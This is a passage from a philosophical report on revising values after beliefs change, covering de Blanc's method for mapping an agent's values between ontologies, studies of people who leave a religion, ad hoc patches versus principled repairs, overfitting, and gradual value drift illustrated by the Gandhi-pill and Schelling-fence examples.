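| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent still wants to be at the right-hand end of the corridor, as de Blanc thought it should. He conceded that, "stretching plausibility a bit", it might stand one step short of the end because the corridor is longer than it expected, but his method gives that position no value.

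This test is easy because the agent can see when it is at the right-hand end, and that sensation exists in both ontologies, so any sensible map will match the two right-hand ends. The inner places all look alike, so the agent can tell them apart only by what happens when it moves.

### Half a value

To try a harder case, suppose the agent's goal had been the second place from the left. This calculation and the others in this part, apart from the figures credited to de Blanc, are original to this report. Write φᵢⱼ for the probability that new place j maps to old place i. The value of new place j is

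v₁(j) = Σᵢ φᵢⱼ v₀(i) = φ₂ⱼ,

because only the second old place has any value. The new second place is therefore worth 1 and the middle place about 0.5.

Whether the middle place deserves this depends on why the agent wanted to be in the second place. If it wanted to be one step from the left wall, the middle place should be worth nothing. If it wanted to be a third of the way along, the new second place is a quarter of the way along and the middle is halfway, so neither matches exactly, and the middle is further off. If it wanted to be in the left half of the corridor but away from the wall, the middle is a borderline case, and half the value seems fair.

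De Blanc's method gives the same answer for each of these reasons, because the half comes from the shape of the corridor. Swapping left and right leaves both corridors unchanged, so every pair of maps has a mirror image with the same total. If one pair is better than all the others, it must be its own mirror image, so it must divide the middle place equally between the two inner places of the old corridor.

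The value 0.503 is a compromise, not a measure of the agent's uncertainty about which old place it is really in. The agent may know that it is in the middle of five places, and since the corridor with four places never existed, there is no further fact for it to be unsure of. The compromise can lead the agent into a mistake. It would choose the middle place for certain over a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of the second place and a 60 per cent chance of a place worth nothing. If all it ever wanted was to be one step from the wall, it would have given up its only chance of getting there.

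Splitting the probability between two places does no harm for some goals. If the agent had valued both inner places of the old corridor equally, the middle place would keep practically its full value, because the two probabilities add up to 0.999. This is clearly right, since such an agent only wanted to stay away from the walls.

The middle place is also where predictions made in one ontology match the other least well. If the agent uses the old ontology to predict a step to the right from the middle, it gives the correct place a probability of 0.36 and the right-hand end 0.50. Translating from one ontology to the other and back must lose some information, because five places have to pass through four. De Blanc remarks that the round trip nearly recovers the original information. His figures bear this out for the two ends and roughly for the second and fourth places, which return to themselves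 with a probability of 0.715. The middle place returns to itself with a probability of 0.276 and is more likely to come back as one of its neighbours.

### What matching predictions can miss

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is impractical for large ontologies and defined only for a certain class of them. For the corridor, φ contains 20 probabilities. For two ontologies with a thousand states each, it would contain a million, and a person's picture of the world would need far more than a thousand states. He leaves open what to do if the agent gets new senses, if the two ontologies divide time into steps of different lengths, or if states form a continuum. A faster computer might help with some of this, but a translation could still match predictions and miss what mattered.

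Anna's case shows this in a form small enough to work out exactly (again, the calculation is original to this report). Suppose her old ontology had just two states. In one, the grave is tidy and her mother is watching, which is worth 1. In the other, the grave is tidy and nobody is watching, which is worth 0. The two look exactly alike to Anna, and neither ever turns into the other. Her new ontology has a single state, in which the grave is tidy. If φ maps this to the first old state with probability p and to the second with probability 1 − p, and the only action is to go on tidying, de Blanc's total comes to

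−log p − log(1 − p).

This is smallest when p = ½, so under his method Anna should value the tidy grave half as much as she used to. But the correct translation is obvious, because her new belief that nobody is watching matches one of her two old states, which she gave a value of 0. The method can't identify that state because it compares states only by their predictions, and the two old states lead to the same ones.

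Anna might object that an unwatched grave was always worth something to her, because looking after it was a way of being grateful to her mother whether or not anyone saw it. In that case she should correct the 0, which no map between ontologies could have done for her. People seldom work out how much they would value a situation they believe to be impossible, so a change of ontology often requires a new judgement. De Blanc suggests related research on an agent that has a single model with values for only some of its states and generalises from those to the rest.

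### When one thing turns out to be two

Anna lost something she had valued, but a discovery can also divide one valued thing into several. Daniel has always put his family first. By "family" he meant both his blood relatives and the people he grew up with, and he assumed they were the same people. At forty he learns that the hospital switched him with another baby. The sister he grew up with is not related to him by blood, and he has a biological brother he has never met.

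The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong uses the term *model splintering* for changes like this, in which old ideas no longer clearly apply. In *Technical model refinement formalism* (2020), most of which a later version has replaced, he describes a model by a set of features F, a set of environments E and a probability distribution Q. He wanted a framework broad enough to describe the move from one imperfect model to another. This suits Neurath's analogy, because his sailors have no perfect ship to compare theirs with.

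For Daniel, sharing blood and growing up together are two features. In his old model Q made it practically certain that anyone who had one of them also had the other. Let U be 1 for a person he grew up with and 0 for anyone else, and let B be 1 for a blood relation and 0 for anyone else. His old concern for a person could then have been

αU + (1 − α)B

for any α between 0 and 1, because U and B always had the same value. All these formulas gave the same answer for everyone, as he then described them. Now they disagree, since his sister gets α and his unknown brother gets 1 − α. Nor are these the only possibilities. He could decide that either feature is enough and put both of them first.

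If De Blanc's method finds a single best map, it would assign a number to each sibling. It seems more useful for Daniel to see that his old value fits many answers, because he then knows that he has to decide and can't find the answer in his past preferences.

Minimal mutilation doesn't settle his decision either. If he counts changes in his concern for the people he knows, α = 1 is the smallest change, because he still cares about his sister as he did before. If he counts changes to a principle he has often repeated, such as "blood comes first", α = 0 is smaller. α = 1 seems better to most people who imagine themselves in his position, probably because they think his sister mattered to him because of their shared childhood. That is a judgement about what was valuable in the old arrangement rather than a measurement of the size of the change.

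### People who leave a religion

De Blanc thought designers of artificial agents should find out how people reinterpret their values when their ontologies change. People who leave a religion are an obvious group to study, because many of them stop believing in a God whose commands and approval had been part of how they stated their values. But leaving a religion doesn't always involve such a change, since someone can stop calling herself a Christian and still believe in God.

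*Religious residue* (Van Tongeren, DeWall and colleagues, 2020) compared people who are religious, people who used to be, and people who never were. Its first study covered 3,071 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong, about 21 per cent of whom had left a religion (Young, 2020, *People who have lost their religion show “residues” of religious past*). In all three places, those who had left scored between the other two groups on several measures, including how helpful they considered themselves and how much they wanted everyone in a group to do well.

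A second study, with 1,626 people, tested what participants did as well as what they said. They could donate part of their payment to Save the Children, and people who had left religion gave less than religious people but more than people who had never been religious. Participants could also volunteer five to fifteen minutes for another survey. Among those who volunteered, religious people offered more time than either of the other groups.

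Young points out that participants in both studies first answered questions about their religion, which may have reminded current and former believers that they were supposed to be generous. Van Tongeren thinks this is unlikely because participants also answered many other questions. A study that asked about religion last would be a better answer to her objection.

The third and largest study used data on 31,604 people in New Zealand. Volunteering was about twice as common among religious people as among the non-religious. In any given year, a person was much more likely to leave religion and keep volunteering than to leave and stop volunteering. This fits the idea that people keep their values after losing their faith, but Young notes that volunteering may be part of how people see themselves, with or without religion. People may also keep volunteering because their help is still needed.

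*Religious Identity and Morality* reports three studies that asked about values more directly. They had 312, 957 and 2,071 participants and covered the "moral foundations" that some psychologists think underlie moral judgement: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Religious people endorsed these most and people who had never been religious endorsed them least, with leavers in between. Fairness was an exception, which leavers and religious people supported about equally, according to *Faith still shapes morals and values even after people are done*, an article in The Conversation by two of the researchers.

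The same researchers also used a survey that followed young Americans from adolescence into their twenties. Leavers fell between the other groups in how much they valued security, conformity and tradition. The pattern for benevolence was similar, but the difference between leavers and people who had never been religious was not statistically significant. The old values persisted most strongly among former evangelical Protestants, and in general they seemed to fade the longer people had been away from religion.

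Gayman (2021) reports in *‘Residue effect’* that leavers were more likely than people who had never been religious to endorse independence, pleasure and achievement, so they did not fall halfway between the other two groups on every value. The researchers speculate that these may feel like new freedoms to someone whose religion had restricted them. If so, some values survive the change of ontology while others change in reaction to it, and a method that only preserved the old structure would predict only the values that survive.

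Political views seem to behave in the second way. *Religious Dones Become More Politically Liberal After Leaving Religion* (2025), with 11,017 participants in three countries, found that people who had left religion were more liberal than religious people and, in the pooled adult samples, even more liberal than people who had never been religious. In one of its long-term studies, with 1,857 adolescents and young adults, leaving religion predicted a later shift toward liberal views. PsyPost's *Study finds a shift toward liberal politics after leaving religion* reports no evidence in another of the long-term samples that the difference depended on how long ago people had left.

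A more recent survey found no persistence. *Morality, Spirituality, and Residual Religion* (2026), a poster on 1,304 American adults, reported no significant differences between the three groups on a questionnaire about cooperative values such as family loyalty, heroism and deference. Only 20 per cent of the leavers said they had once been deeply committed to their religion. A poster deserves less weight than the larger published studies, but that figure raises a doubt about all of them, because someone who went to church at Christmas because her parents did had little religious structure to carry over.

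A simpler explanation of why people who leave a religion so often fall between believers and non-believers may be that they were always less devout than those who stayed. Hui, Cheung and colleagues examined this in *Psychological changes during faith exit* (2018) by surveying 632 Chinese Protestants before any of them left the faith. Over the next three years, 188 left. Before leaving, these 188 already had beliefs and values closer to those of non-believers in other studies than to those of believers. After they left, their values changed much as those of the people who stayed did, except that the value they placed on stimulation rose more.

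Hui and colleagues conclude that people's beliefs and values may begin to change long before they leave. Some may therefore change in the opposite order to Anna, and stop caring about what their church cares about before they give up its theology. When such a person's ontology changes, she has no old values left to translate because she has already revised them.

### Surviving values can still be wrong

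Even if every study had found strong persistence, that would not show that people were right to keep the values that persisted. The John Templeton Foundation, in *Here's how religion imprints us even when we walk away*, attributes the persistence partly to religion providing a strong cognitive framework that is hard to shake. This may well explain why the values persist, but it doesn't justify keeping them. A belief can be hard to shake even after the evidence for it is gone, as it was for the students who still believed in their talent for spotting fake suicide notes after learning that their scores were random.

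A man who leaves a strict church might find, ten years later, that he still gives money to refugees and still feels disgust at his nephew's marriage to another man. He used to explain both by what God wanted, and he no longer believes in God. But refugees are still cold and hungry in his new picture of the world, so he has a reason to keep helping them that doesn't depend on God. If he looks for a similar reason for the disgust and finds only that he has always felt it, he has grounds to give it up, even though it survived his loss of faith just as his generosity did.

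If his generosity faded, that wouldn't count against it either. The values of people who left religion long ago may come to resemble those of people who were never religious, either because they have thought things through or merely because they have made new friends. For the same reason, Anna learns little about the value of tidying the grave from still wanting to do it. She learns more by asking whether gratitude to her mother still makes sense to her now that her mother can't receive it.

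## Telling a repair from a patch

Suppose the man who left a strict church now believes that people should be free to marry whoever they love. He still feels disgust at his nephew's marriage to another man, and he takes the disgust as a sign that the marriage is wrong. He could remove the conflict by deciding that everyone except his nephew should be free to marry whoever they love. This belief is absurd, but it satisfies the maxim of minimal mutilation very well, because hardly anything else he believes would have to change.

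His exception is an ad hoc patch, a change made only to remove one conflict, with no support or use beyond it.

### Why the smallest change is often an exception

Clara believes that people must keep their promises. She has promised to return a friend's hunting knife, and the friend, who has become suicidal, asks for it back. (The case is a variant of one in Plato.) Clara is sure she shouldn't hand it over.

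Write R(x) for the verdict that her principle gives on any case x, and c for the case of the knife. If she trusts her own verdict on c, she needs a new principle R′ that agrees with it. The smallest change is

R′(c) = her own verdict, and R′(x) = R(x) for every other x.

The principle is now that people must keep their promises, except the promise about this knife. Any other principle that agrees with her about the knife also changes the verdict on at least one other case. So this exception is the smallest change under any measure that counts a set of changes as larger than any other set it contains, which is all Hansson required of a measure.

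A better principle would be that a promise doesn't bind when keeping it would seriously harm the person it was made to. This changes whether many other promises bind, and under the maxim each of those changes counts against the principle. But those changes make the principle useful, since Clara will never face the case of the knife again.

She could also keep her old principle and decide that she was wrong about the knife. That changes only one verdict too, so counting changed verdicts doesn't help her choose between making the exception and keeping the principle.

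### Ad hoc changes in science

Karl Popper thought that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would refute it. He allowed scientists to save a theory that fails a test by adding an assumption, but only if the assumption doesn't make the theory harder to refute. Suppose a dowser fails to find water and explains that the sceptics in the crowd disturbed him. If he means that he will succeed once they go home, he has made a new claim that we can check. If he means only that something must have disturbed him, as it does whenever he fails, no result could count against him.

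Imre Lakatos judged whole series of changes. He called a research programme progressive if its changes lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if they only catch up with what observers have already found. The assumption that led astronomers to Neptune was progressive, because they could use it to calculate where to point their telescopes. They tried the same with Mercury, assuming there was a planet closer to the sun, which they named Vulcan, but nobody ever found it. The assumption was wrong, but it wasn't a patch in Popper's sense, because astronomers could test it by looking for the planet.

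### What can replace a new prediction

Clara can't point a telescope at her revised principle. She can do three other things that serve some of the same purpose.

Clara can test her principle about harm by applying it to cases she hasn't thought about. It implies that she needn't keep a promise to buy whisky for a man who has since joined Alcoholics Anonymous, and she can ask herself whether that seems right. This check is weaker than an observation because the person judging the new case also proposed the principle. Clara can make it stronger by judging the cases before she works out what the principle implies, or by asking someone who has never heard of the principle to judge them.

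Clara can look for support among her other values. She thinks promises matter mainly because people need to be able to rely on each other, and her friend can hardly rely on her to help him kill himself. None of her other values concerns this particular knife.

Clara can also explain why she used to think otherwise. Nearly every promise she has made was harmless to keep, so she had no reason to notice that the rule needed a limit. If she had instead rejected her verdict about the knife, she would have had to explain what misled her, and it is hard to think of a plausible explanation.

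### Overfitting

Statisticians have a more exact account of what goes wrong when a theory fits every piece of data. Williamson explains it with curves in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom* (2023), a draft chapter of his book *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* (2024). If a scientist measures a quantity *y* at *n* different values of another quantity *x*, she can find an equation with *n* adjustable numbers whose curve passes through every point. But some of her measurements are probably wrong, and the curve passes through those too.

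For example, suppose that *y* is really equal to *x*, and that a scientist makes four measurements: 1, 2, 3 and, by mistake, 5 instead of 4. This equation fits all four perfectly:

y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) / 6.

The best straight line, y = 1.3x − 0.5, misses every point by a little, but one small error has done only modest harm to its predictions, while ruining the curve's. When x is 5, the line gives 6 and the curve gives 9. When x is 10, the line gives 12.5 and the curve gives 94.

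This is overfitting. Scientists call a theory's adjustable numbers *degrees of freedom*, and Williamson quotes their warning that "with enough degrees of freedom, you can model anything." If scientists can adjust a theory to fit any measurement, a wrong measurement will never stand out. They therefore prefer a theory with few adjustable numbers, even if it fits the data less closely.

Counting these numbers is only a rough guide, as Williamson points out. A wave needs just three, for its height, frequency and position, but at a high enough frequency it can pass through all sorts of points that have nothing to do with waves. Counting the clauses of a moral principle is no more reliable, because the uncle could define "marriageable" to cover everyone except his nephew, and then say that marriageable people should be free to marry whoever they love.

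### Williamson's charge against philosophers

Williamson thinks that many philosophers overfit. Their data are verdicts on imaginary cases, and they often treat one verdict as enough to refute a theory. For example, philosophers once defined knowledge as justified true belief. In 1963, Edmund Gettier described cases that this definition got wrong. In a similar case, a woman reads the right time from a clock without realizing that it has stopped. Her belief is true and justified, but most people say she doesn't know the time. Philosophers added a condition to the definition, others found a case that the new definition got wrong, and this went on for decades. Williamson compares this to the way old astronomers added another circle to a planet's path whenever the planet strayed from it, and to Lakatos's degenerating programmes.

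The method is risky because it is *error-fragile*, a term he takes from Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg. If a single verdict can refute a theory for good, one wrong verdict can make philosophers discard a true theory. Even if each of sixty verdicts has a 95 per cent chance of being right, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that all sixty are right is below 5 per cent.

Other people's agreement doesn't help much either. Williamson argues that people share heuristics, mental short cuts that usually work but lead everyone into the same mistakes. In another chapter, *Heuristics*, he calls the results "fool's counterexamples", by analogy with fool's gold.

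This could give anyone an easy way out of an awkward verdict, so he sets a high standard for dismissing one. A philosopher who still wanted to define knowledge as justified true belief would have to:

- say which heuristic is to blame
- give independent evidence that people use it
- show how it produces the verdict on Gettier's cases
- explain why the word "know" nevertheless refers to justified true belief.

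Williamson knows of no promising attempt to do this, and he rejects the definition for several other reasons. He doubts that overfitting has made philosophers miss any correct definitions of this sort, because he doesn't think any exist.

Some readers think the charge is too crude. One commenter on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2025) calls it "a very rough description" of work in the philosophy of language. Williamson allows that adding to a theory is sometimes worthwhile. Around 1960, Saul Kripke added "possible worlds" to the models that logicians use, so that a sentence could be true in one world and false in another. This extra degree of freedom transformed the study of necessity and possibility.

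Trusting simple theories over verdicts can also lead to strange conclusions. Most people would say that losing one hair never turns a man who isn't bald into a man who is. But if that verdict is applied repeatedly, it implies that a man with no hair at all isn't bald. Williamson blames a heuristic for such verdicts, and Greco, in *Biting Bullets*, considers the alternative that losing one particular hair does make a man bald. Someone willing to believe that for the sake of a simple theory could come to believe nearly anything for the same reason.

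A scientist can measure again with a better instrument, but when Clara judges a new case, she uses the same moral sense that may have failed her before. If her principle and her verdicts keep conflicting, she learns that at least one is wrong, but not which. She also has less reason than a physicist to expect the truth to be simple. If she cares about honesty, kindness and fairness, her values may be too complicated for a simple principle to capture.

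These are reasons to be cautious about how far to carry the analogy, but the danger still arises whenever someone fits a principle to verdicts that may include a mistake. Williamson asks only for somewhat more weight on simplicity and strength.

### Ten decisions about exams

Helen, a head teacher, decides which pupils may resit an exam. She wants to write down her policy, so she looks back at her last ten decisions. She let seven pupils resit after illnesses and bereavements. She refused two who had overslept, and one whose bus had broken down. Nine of the ten fit a simple principle:

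*Pupils may resit if something outside their control kept them from doing their best.*

The boy on the bus doesn't fit. Helen remembers that refusing him seemed fair, so she adds "unless the cause was a problem with transport", and her policy now fits all ten.

The tenth decision was the mistake. The boy had been rude to her that week, and she mistook her annoyance for a sense of fairness. The next year she had six new cases.

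| New case | Simple principle | With the exception |
|---|---|---|
| A girl has a migraine | Resit | Resit |
| A boy wrote down the wrong date | No resit | No resit |
| A boy's grandmother dies that morning | Resit | Resit |
| A girl's train hits a fallen tree | Resit | No resit |
| A girl's father can't start his car | Resit | No resit |
| A driver knocks a boy off his bicycle | Resit | Unclear |

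The simple principle is right in all six cases. The policy with the exception is right in three, wrong in two, and unclear in the last, because Helen has to decide whether a road accident counts as a problem with transport. She can hardly refuse a boy with a broken arm, so she adds "except where the pupil was hurt". Then she has to decide whether the girl on the train, who was badly shaken, was hurt.

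Helen could have avoided these errors with a narrower exception, "unless the pupil was on that bus on that day". This fits all ten old decisions and agrees with the simple principle about every new case. But it hides the mistake in the tenth decision. If she had left that decision as a misfit, she might have wondered about it, remembered the rudeness, and let the boy resit.

The simple principle did well only because the tenth decision was wrong. If it had been right, perhaps because the school sends a taxi for anyone who rings, the results would have been reversed. When Helen writes her policy she doesn't know which it is, but she can estimate. Suppose she makes the wrong decision in 5 per cent of cases, and that before looking at the boy's case she would have given a 2 per cent chance that transport deserves an exception. Write *k* for the number of transport cases in which she refused.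 If the decisions are independent, then

odds that the exception is right = (0.02 / 0.98) × (0.95 / 0.05)ᵏ.

With one refusal, the chance that the exception is right is about 28 per cent, so Helen should suspect the decision and keep the principle. With two, it rises to about 88 per cent, and she should add the exception. The figures are invented, but the lesson doesn't depend much on them. One odd verdict usually isn't enough to justify an exception, but a few independent ones may be. If Helen had refused two boys on two buses because both had been rude to her, the second refusal would add no evidence for the exception.

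### Quine and Ullian's other virtues

In *The Web of Belief*, Quine and J. S. Ullian ask that a hypothesis be conservative, modest, simple, general, refutable and precise. Rott observes that only conservatism requires comparing a system of beliefs with the one that came before. We can judge how simple or general a system is by looking at it alone. He adds that philosophers of science have concentrated on qualities like simplicity and logicians on conservatism, and he thinks they should combine their efforts.

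This explains why conservatism needs the other five criteria to balance it. Helen can discover that her new policy is bad by checking it against those criteria, but not by asking only how far it is from her old decisions.

*Simplicity* and *generality* both favour the principle without the exception, because that version is shorter and treats every kind of misfortune alike. So does *refutability*, because if Helen, like the dowser, is ready to add a clause whenever a decision doesn't fit, no decision will ever count against her policy.

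*Modesty* means claiming no more than one needs to. Helen's exception narrows the principle, but it also adds a claim, that pupils with transport problems should *not* resit. It would be more modest to adopt the principle for everything else and leave transport undecided until she has seen more cases.

The exception is, if anything, more *precise*, because it is easier to tell whether a bus broke down than whether something was outside a pupil's control. Many bad rules are also precise in this way, and officials often like them for it.

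The virtues therefore conflict. Harman, Bienkowski and colleagues, in *Measuring Change and Coherence in Evaluating Potential Change in View*, propose a simpler balance between the amount of change and the gain in explanatory coherence. A patch changes little but does badly on this balance because it explains nothing. For example, "except my nephew" doesn't help the uncle understand why anyone should or shouldn't marry.

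### What people do with an inconsistency

Psychologists have tested whether people change their beliefs as little as possible when they learn something that contradicts them. Johnson-Laird, Girotto and Legrenzi (2004), in *Reasoning from Inconsistency to Consistency*, argue that people use their knowledge of causes to explain how the inconsistency came about. In one of their problems, described in Johnson-Laird (2010), participants read that a gun fires whenever someone pulls its trigger, and then that someone had pulled the trigger and nothing had happened. They had to explain why.

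Participants only needed to answer that the first statement isn't always true, but they typically said something like "someone emptied the gun and there were no bullets in its chamber", which adds two new beliefs to the story.

In a follow-up, more than 500 high-school graduates in Italy ranked explanations by how probable they were. They ranked a cause together with its effect (someone emptied the gun *and* there were no bullets) above either part alone. That ranking must be wrong, because two things can't both be true more often than one of them is. *The evaluation of diagnostic explanations for inconsistencies* (Legrenzi and Johnson-Laird, 2005) reports the same error in two experiments.

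In 2009 Johnson-Laird and Clare Walsh published four experiments that tested minimal change against explanation. In one problem, participants read that a drink with sugar in it gives you energy, that this drink contains sugar, and that it doesn't give you energy. Giving up the claim that this drink contains sugar is usually counted as the smaller change, because giving up the general claim also means losing everything else that follows from it. But 72 per cent of the explanations revised the general claim, and only 14 per cent revised the claim about this drink's sugar.

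In another problem, participants read that anyone who follows a certain diet loses weight, that anyone who follows it gets enough iron, and that John followed it. In one experiment, they first drew their conclusions and then learned that John had not lost weight. This does not contradict the conclusion that he got enough iron, so by the standard of minimal change they should have kept it. They rejected it in 51 per cent of cases and kept it in only 15 per cent. Most of those who rejected it had decided that John never followed the diet, which left them with no reason to think he got enough iron.

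Khemlani and Johnson-Laird (2015), in *Domino effects in causal contradictions*, found a similar effect with short stories. In one, David put a book on the shelf, the shelf collapsed, and the vase broke. Participants then read that David had not put a book on the shelf. In stories of this kind, participants still accepted the second event in only 21 per cent of answers and the third in 30 per cent. When the three events were unrelated, the figures were 80 and 100 per cent. So participants weren't simply losing trust in a story that had turned out to be partly false.

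None of this shows that people *should* make larger changes. The Italian graduates' preference for fuller explanations was partly a mistake about probability. *Human-Aware Belief Revision* (2024) takes the experiments as a reason to put explanation ahead of minimal change in formal models of how people revise beliefs. That is sensible if the aim is to suit the people concerned, but it doesn't make their revisions correct. The experiments also differ from Ruth's problem, because people wouldn't much mind giving up the beliefs tested, such as one about John's diet. As Elio and Pelletier say of their own earlier work in *Belief Change as Propositional Update*, the "beliefs" were sentences that the experimenters asked people to accept.

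Still, the answers show what a good exception looks like. Many participants rescued a general claim by naming something that would stop it from holding, such as "unless there are no bullets." That exception applies to every gun, and anyone who understands how guns work can see why. "Unless it is this gun" would have been useless, even though it would have removed the inconsistency just as well.

Explaining an inconsistency can make inconsistencies harder to detect. *Latest results* (2012), a note from Johnson-Laird's research group, summarises five studies by him and Khemlani that found this effect. Another of the group's pages, *Explanatory reasoning*, adds that it can happen whether or not the explanation is true. Helen might tell herself that pupils who depend on buses ought to leave earlier, and may then stop noticing that she let a pupil resit after a cold that he could have avoided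 by wearing a coat.

### A test for patches

Someone who has thought of a way to remove a conflict can check it by asking four questions.

1. **Does it remove the conflict?** She should put the new wording in place of the old and look for a contradiction again.
2. **What does it imply about other cases?** She should collect cases that had no part in the conflict, judge them, and only then work out what the new wording implies.
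3. **Does anything else she values support the line it draws?** She can describe the cases on either side of the line without using the new wording, and ask whether she would treat them differently.
4. **Can she explain the earlier mistake?** She needs some evidence for her explanation apart from the fact that it removes the conflict.

A change that fails the first question is useless. One that passes it but fails the other three is a patch. Most changes fall between a patch and a repair, and then she has to use her judgement. The test also needs a conflict to start from, so it won't find errors that never cause one.

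Williamson gives a good example of what the third question can reveal. Some philosophers hold that if you know something, you also know that you know it. Williamson imagines someone who looks from a distance at a round, unmarked clock with one hand and learns roughly where the hand is pointing. He shows that, on modest assumptions, anyone who applies the principle to this case has to treat some points on the dial differently from others, although the dial is the same all the way round. He takes this as a sign that the principle needs an ad hoc adjustment to be kept. Helen's exception similarly treats a pupil delayed by a broken bus differently from one delayed by a burst pipe.

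### Acts that feel free

Ruth, the magistrate, might try to escape her conflict by saying that people deserve to suffer for acts that *feel free*. The burglar felt free when he climbed through the window, whatever scientists say about where his choice came from. The idea is attractive because she could go on sentencing much as before.

It fails the first question as it stands, because she still believes that nobody deserves to suffer for an act of which they were not the ultimate source, and that nobody is the ultimate source of any act. Together these imply that the burglar doesn't deserve to suffer, however free he felt. To remove the contradiction, she also has to change her second statement to say that nobody deserves to suffer for an act that did not feel free, which makes the change larger than it looked.

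Ruth then tries her new wording on other cases. A man commits a theft because a hypnotist planted the idea in his mind, but he feels perfectly free as he does it. Ruth would not punish him, but by her new wording he deserves to suffer. A husband beats his wife and sincerely says that she left him no choice. If it felt that way to him, the new wording excuses him, which appalls Ruth. The new wording does give the right answer about a compulsive thief who feels unable to stop herself, but so would a principle about what she was actually able to do.

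Ruth finds no support among her other values either. Someone tricked into signing a contract usually feels free as he signs, but she would still set the contract aside, because she cares whether someone deceived or threatened him, not how he felt.

Her answer to the fourth question is that she used to think people were the ultimate source of their acts because it feels that way from the inside. This may well be true, and it explains why she was wrong about the source of people's acts. But it doesn't explain why a feeling she now considers misleading should decide who deserves to suffer, so on this evidence the new wording is a patch.

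The repair (2a), that nobody deserves to suffer for an act they did not choose, does better. The husband chose to hit his wife, so (2a) doesn't excuse him. Choice also matters to Ruth elsewhere, in contracts, promises and consent. And she can explain why she once required more than choice. In almost every case that came before her, she took a chosen act to come ultimately from the person who chose it, so she never had to separate the two. She still has trouble with the burglar whose whole upbringing a scientist secretly arranged, and with the hypnotised man, who in some sense chose to steal. These cases are good reasons to doubt (2a), but they don't make it a patch.

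If every change Ruth can think of is a patch, she doesn't have to adopt any of them. Scientists often treat an observation that doesn't fit a theory as an anomaly, and keep using the theory until they understand the observation better. She could do the same with a hard case, unless someone is in a cell waiting for her answer.

### When an exception is legitimate

A principle with an exception may be exactly right. Suppose someone believes that people should always tell the truth, until a murderer at the door asks where her friend is hiding. She then adds an exception for anyone who would use the answer to kill someone. The exception isn't wrong just because one case prompted it. It also covers other cases, such as kidnappers and secret policemen with the same aim. It fits her reasons for valuing honesty, since she owes a murderer no help with his plans. And she can explain why she once thought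 the rule had no exceptions, since she had never faced a case like this.

An exception can mention a particular person and still pass the test. A mother may think that everyone should share their time fairly among those who need it, except that she may give more to her own daughter. Her exception passes because she would allow every other parent the same one, and because she can say what it protects.

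The uncle could try to defend his exception in the same way. He would have to let every other uncle who is disgusted by a nephew's marriage object to it for that reason, including uncles disgusted by a bride of another race. If he can't accept that, he should give up either his general principle or his confidence that his disgust is evidence of anything about the marriage.

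## What many small revisions add up to

The test for patches and the maxim of minimal mutilation both apply to one change at a time. Someone can follow them at every step for forty years and end up with values that would have appalled her at the start. Or she can keep bad values for life if every small change she tries makes them worse.

### Forty-five small steps

Suppose Irene ranks ten values, with honesty at the top and comfort at the bottom. Ten values make 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. When she swaps two neighbours she reverses one pair, and by pairwise distance no change to her ranking could be smaller. But nine swaps are enough to take honesty from the top to the bottom. Another eight take the value that is now first down to the place just above honesty, and so on:

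9 + 8 + 7 + … + 1 = 45.

After 45 swaps she has reversed the whole ranking. If she makes one swap a year from the age of twenty, she finishes at sixty-five, and she never changes her mind about more than one comparison in a year.

Drift is the total distance from the starting values after a series of revisions. It can't be greater than the sum of the steps:

d(V₀, Vₙ) ≤ d(V₀, V₁) + d(V₁, V₂) + … + d(Vₙ₋₁, Vₙ).

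The two sides are equal only if no step undoes part of an earlier one, and none of Irene's steps does. If she swapped neighbours at random, some swaps would cancel others, but in the long run she would still end up with about half the pairs reversed on average (22.5 of the 45), the same as if she had shuffled the list.

We can't tell from the distance alone whether anything has gone wrong, because the same drift could have happened in different ways. Irene might have learned something every year that justified that year's swap, in which case she is like Neurath's sailors, who may eventually replace every timber. Or she might have spent the 45 years in a firm that rewarded slightly more dishonesty each year.

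### A limit fixed in advance

The best-known example of drift for a bad reason comes from *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. Someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into a murderer. He refuses, because he doesn't want people to die. Then he is offered the same sum to take a pill that would reduce his reluctance to murder by only 1 per cent. A man with 99 per cent of Gandhi's reluctance is still very unlikely to kill anyone, and he could give the million to charity and perhaps save lives. So Gandhi takes the pill, and then he gets the same offer again.

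Suppose each pill Gandhi takes removes one percentage point of his original reluctance to kill, and that after careful thought he would go down to 95 per cent and no further. He takes five pills. But he then decides about the sixth with only 95 per cent of his original reluctance, and he doesn't mind going down to 90. At 90 he doesn't mind going down to 85, and this continues until he is killing people.

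A series of steps can lead to a result that the first Gandhi would reject, even if each Gandhi approves of the next step, because this sort of approval isn't transitive. At 100 he accepts a move to 95, and at 95 he accepts a move to 90, but at 100 he does not accept a move to 90. Alexander thinks real slippery slopes work this way whenever people who change a rule also change their opinion about how the rules should change.

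Gandhi could refuse the first pill, but he would be turning down a million dollars to avoid a change that hardly anyone would notice. Alexander suggests that Gandhi set a limit in advance. He could swear to take only five pills, or give his most valued possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. Alexander calls this limit a Schelling fence, after "Schelling point", which he uses for an arbitrary point that takes on special value as a dividing line. Gandhi has to set the limit while he is still at 100, because at 95 he would rather set it at 90.

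The remedy suits Gandhi because he knows beforehand that being paid to take the pills is no evidence that murder matters less. It would suit other people badly. If a young merchant in a slave-trading port had sworn never to move more than five swaps from his present values, the vow would have stopped him from later recognising that the trade was wrong.

A person could instead limit what may cause their values to change, without limiting how far they change. Gandhi might resolve never to change a value for money. He would then stay at 100 and his charity would miss out on five million dollars, but he could still change his mind about violence if someone gave him an argument.

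### Measuring from the last state or the first

Irene could also restrain her drift by measuring every revision from her starting values instead of her latest ones. The difference can matter after only two revisions. Ruth's colleague Martin, who ranked the aims of sentencing as desert, protection, reform, read a study that persuaded him to put reform above desert. Two rankings that did this were equally close to his old one, and he chose protection, reform, desert. A year later he learned that the researchers had invented their data, so he had to choose among the three rankings that put desert back above reform.

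| New ranking | Pairs reversed from his last ranking | Pairs reversed from his first ranking |
|---|---|---|
| protection-desert-reform | 1 | 1 |
| desert-protection-reform | 2 | 0 |
| desert-reform-protection | 3 | 1 |

If Martin measures from his last ranking, he ends up with protection above desert. He never had a reason for that preference, which was a side effect of revising his ranking to fit a study he no longer believes. If he measures from his first ranking, he returns to it, which seems right, since he has learned nothing that he still accepts.

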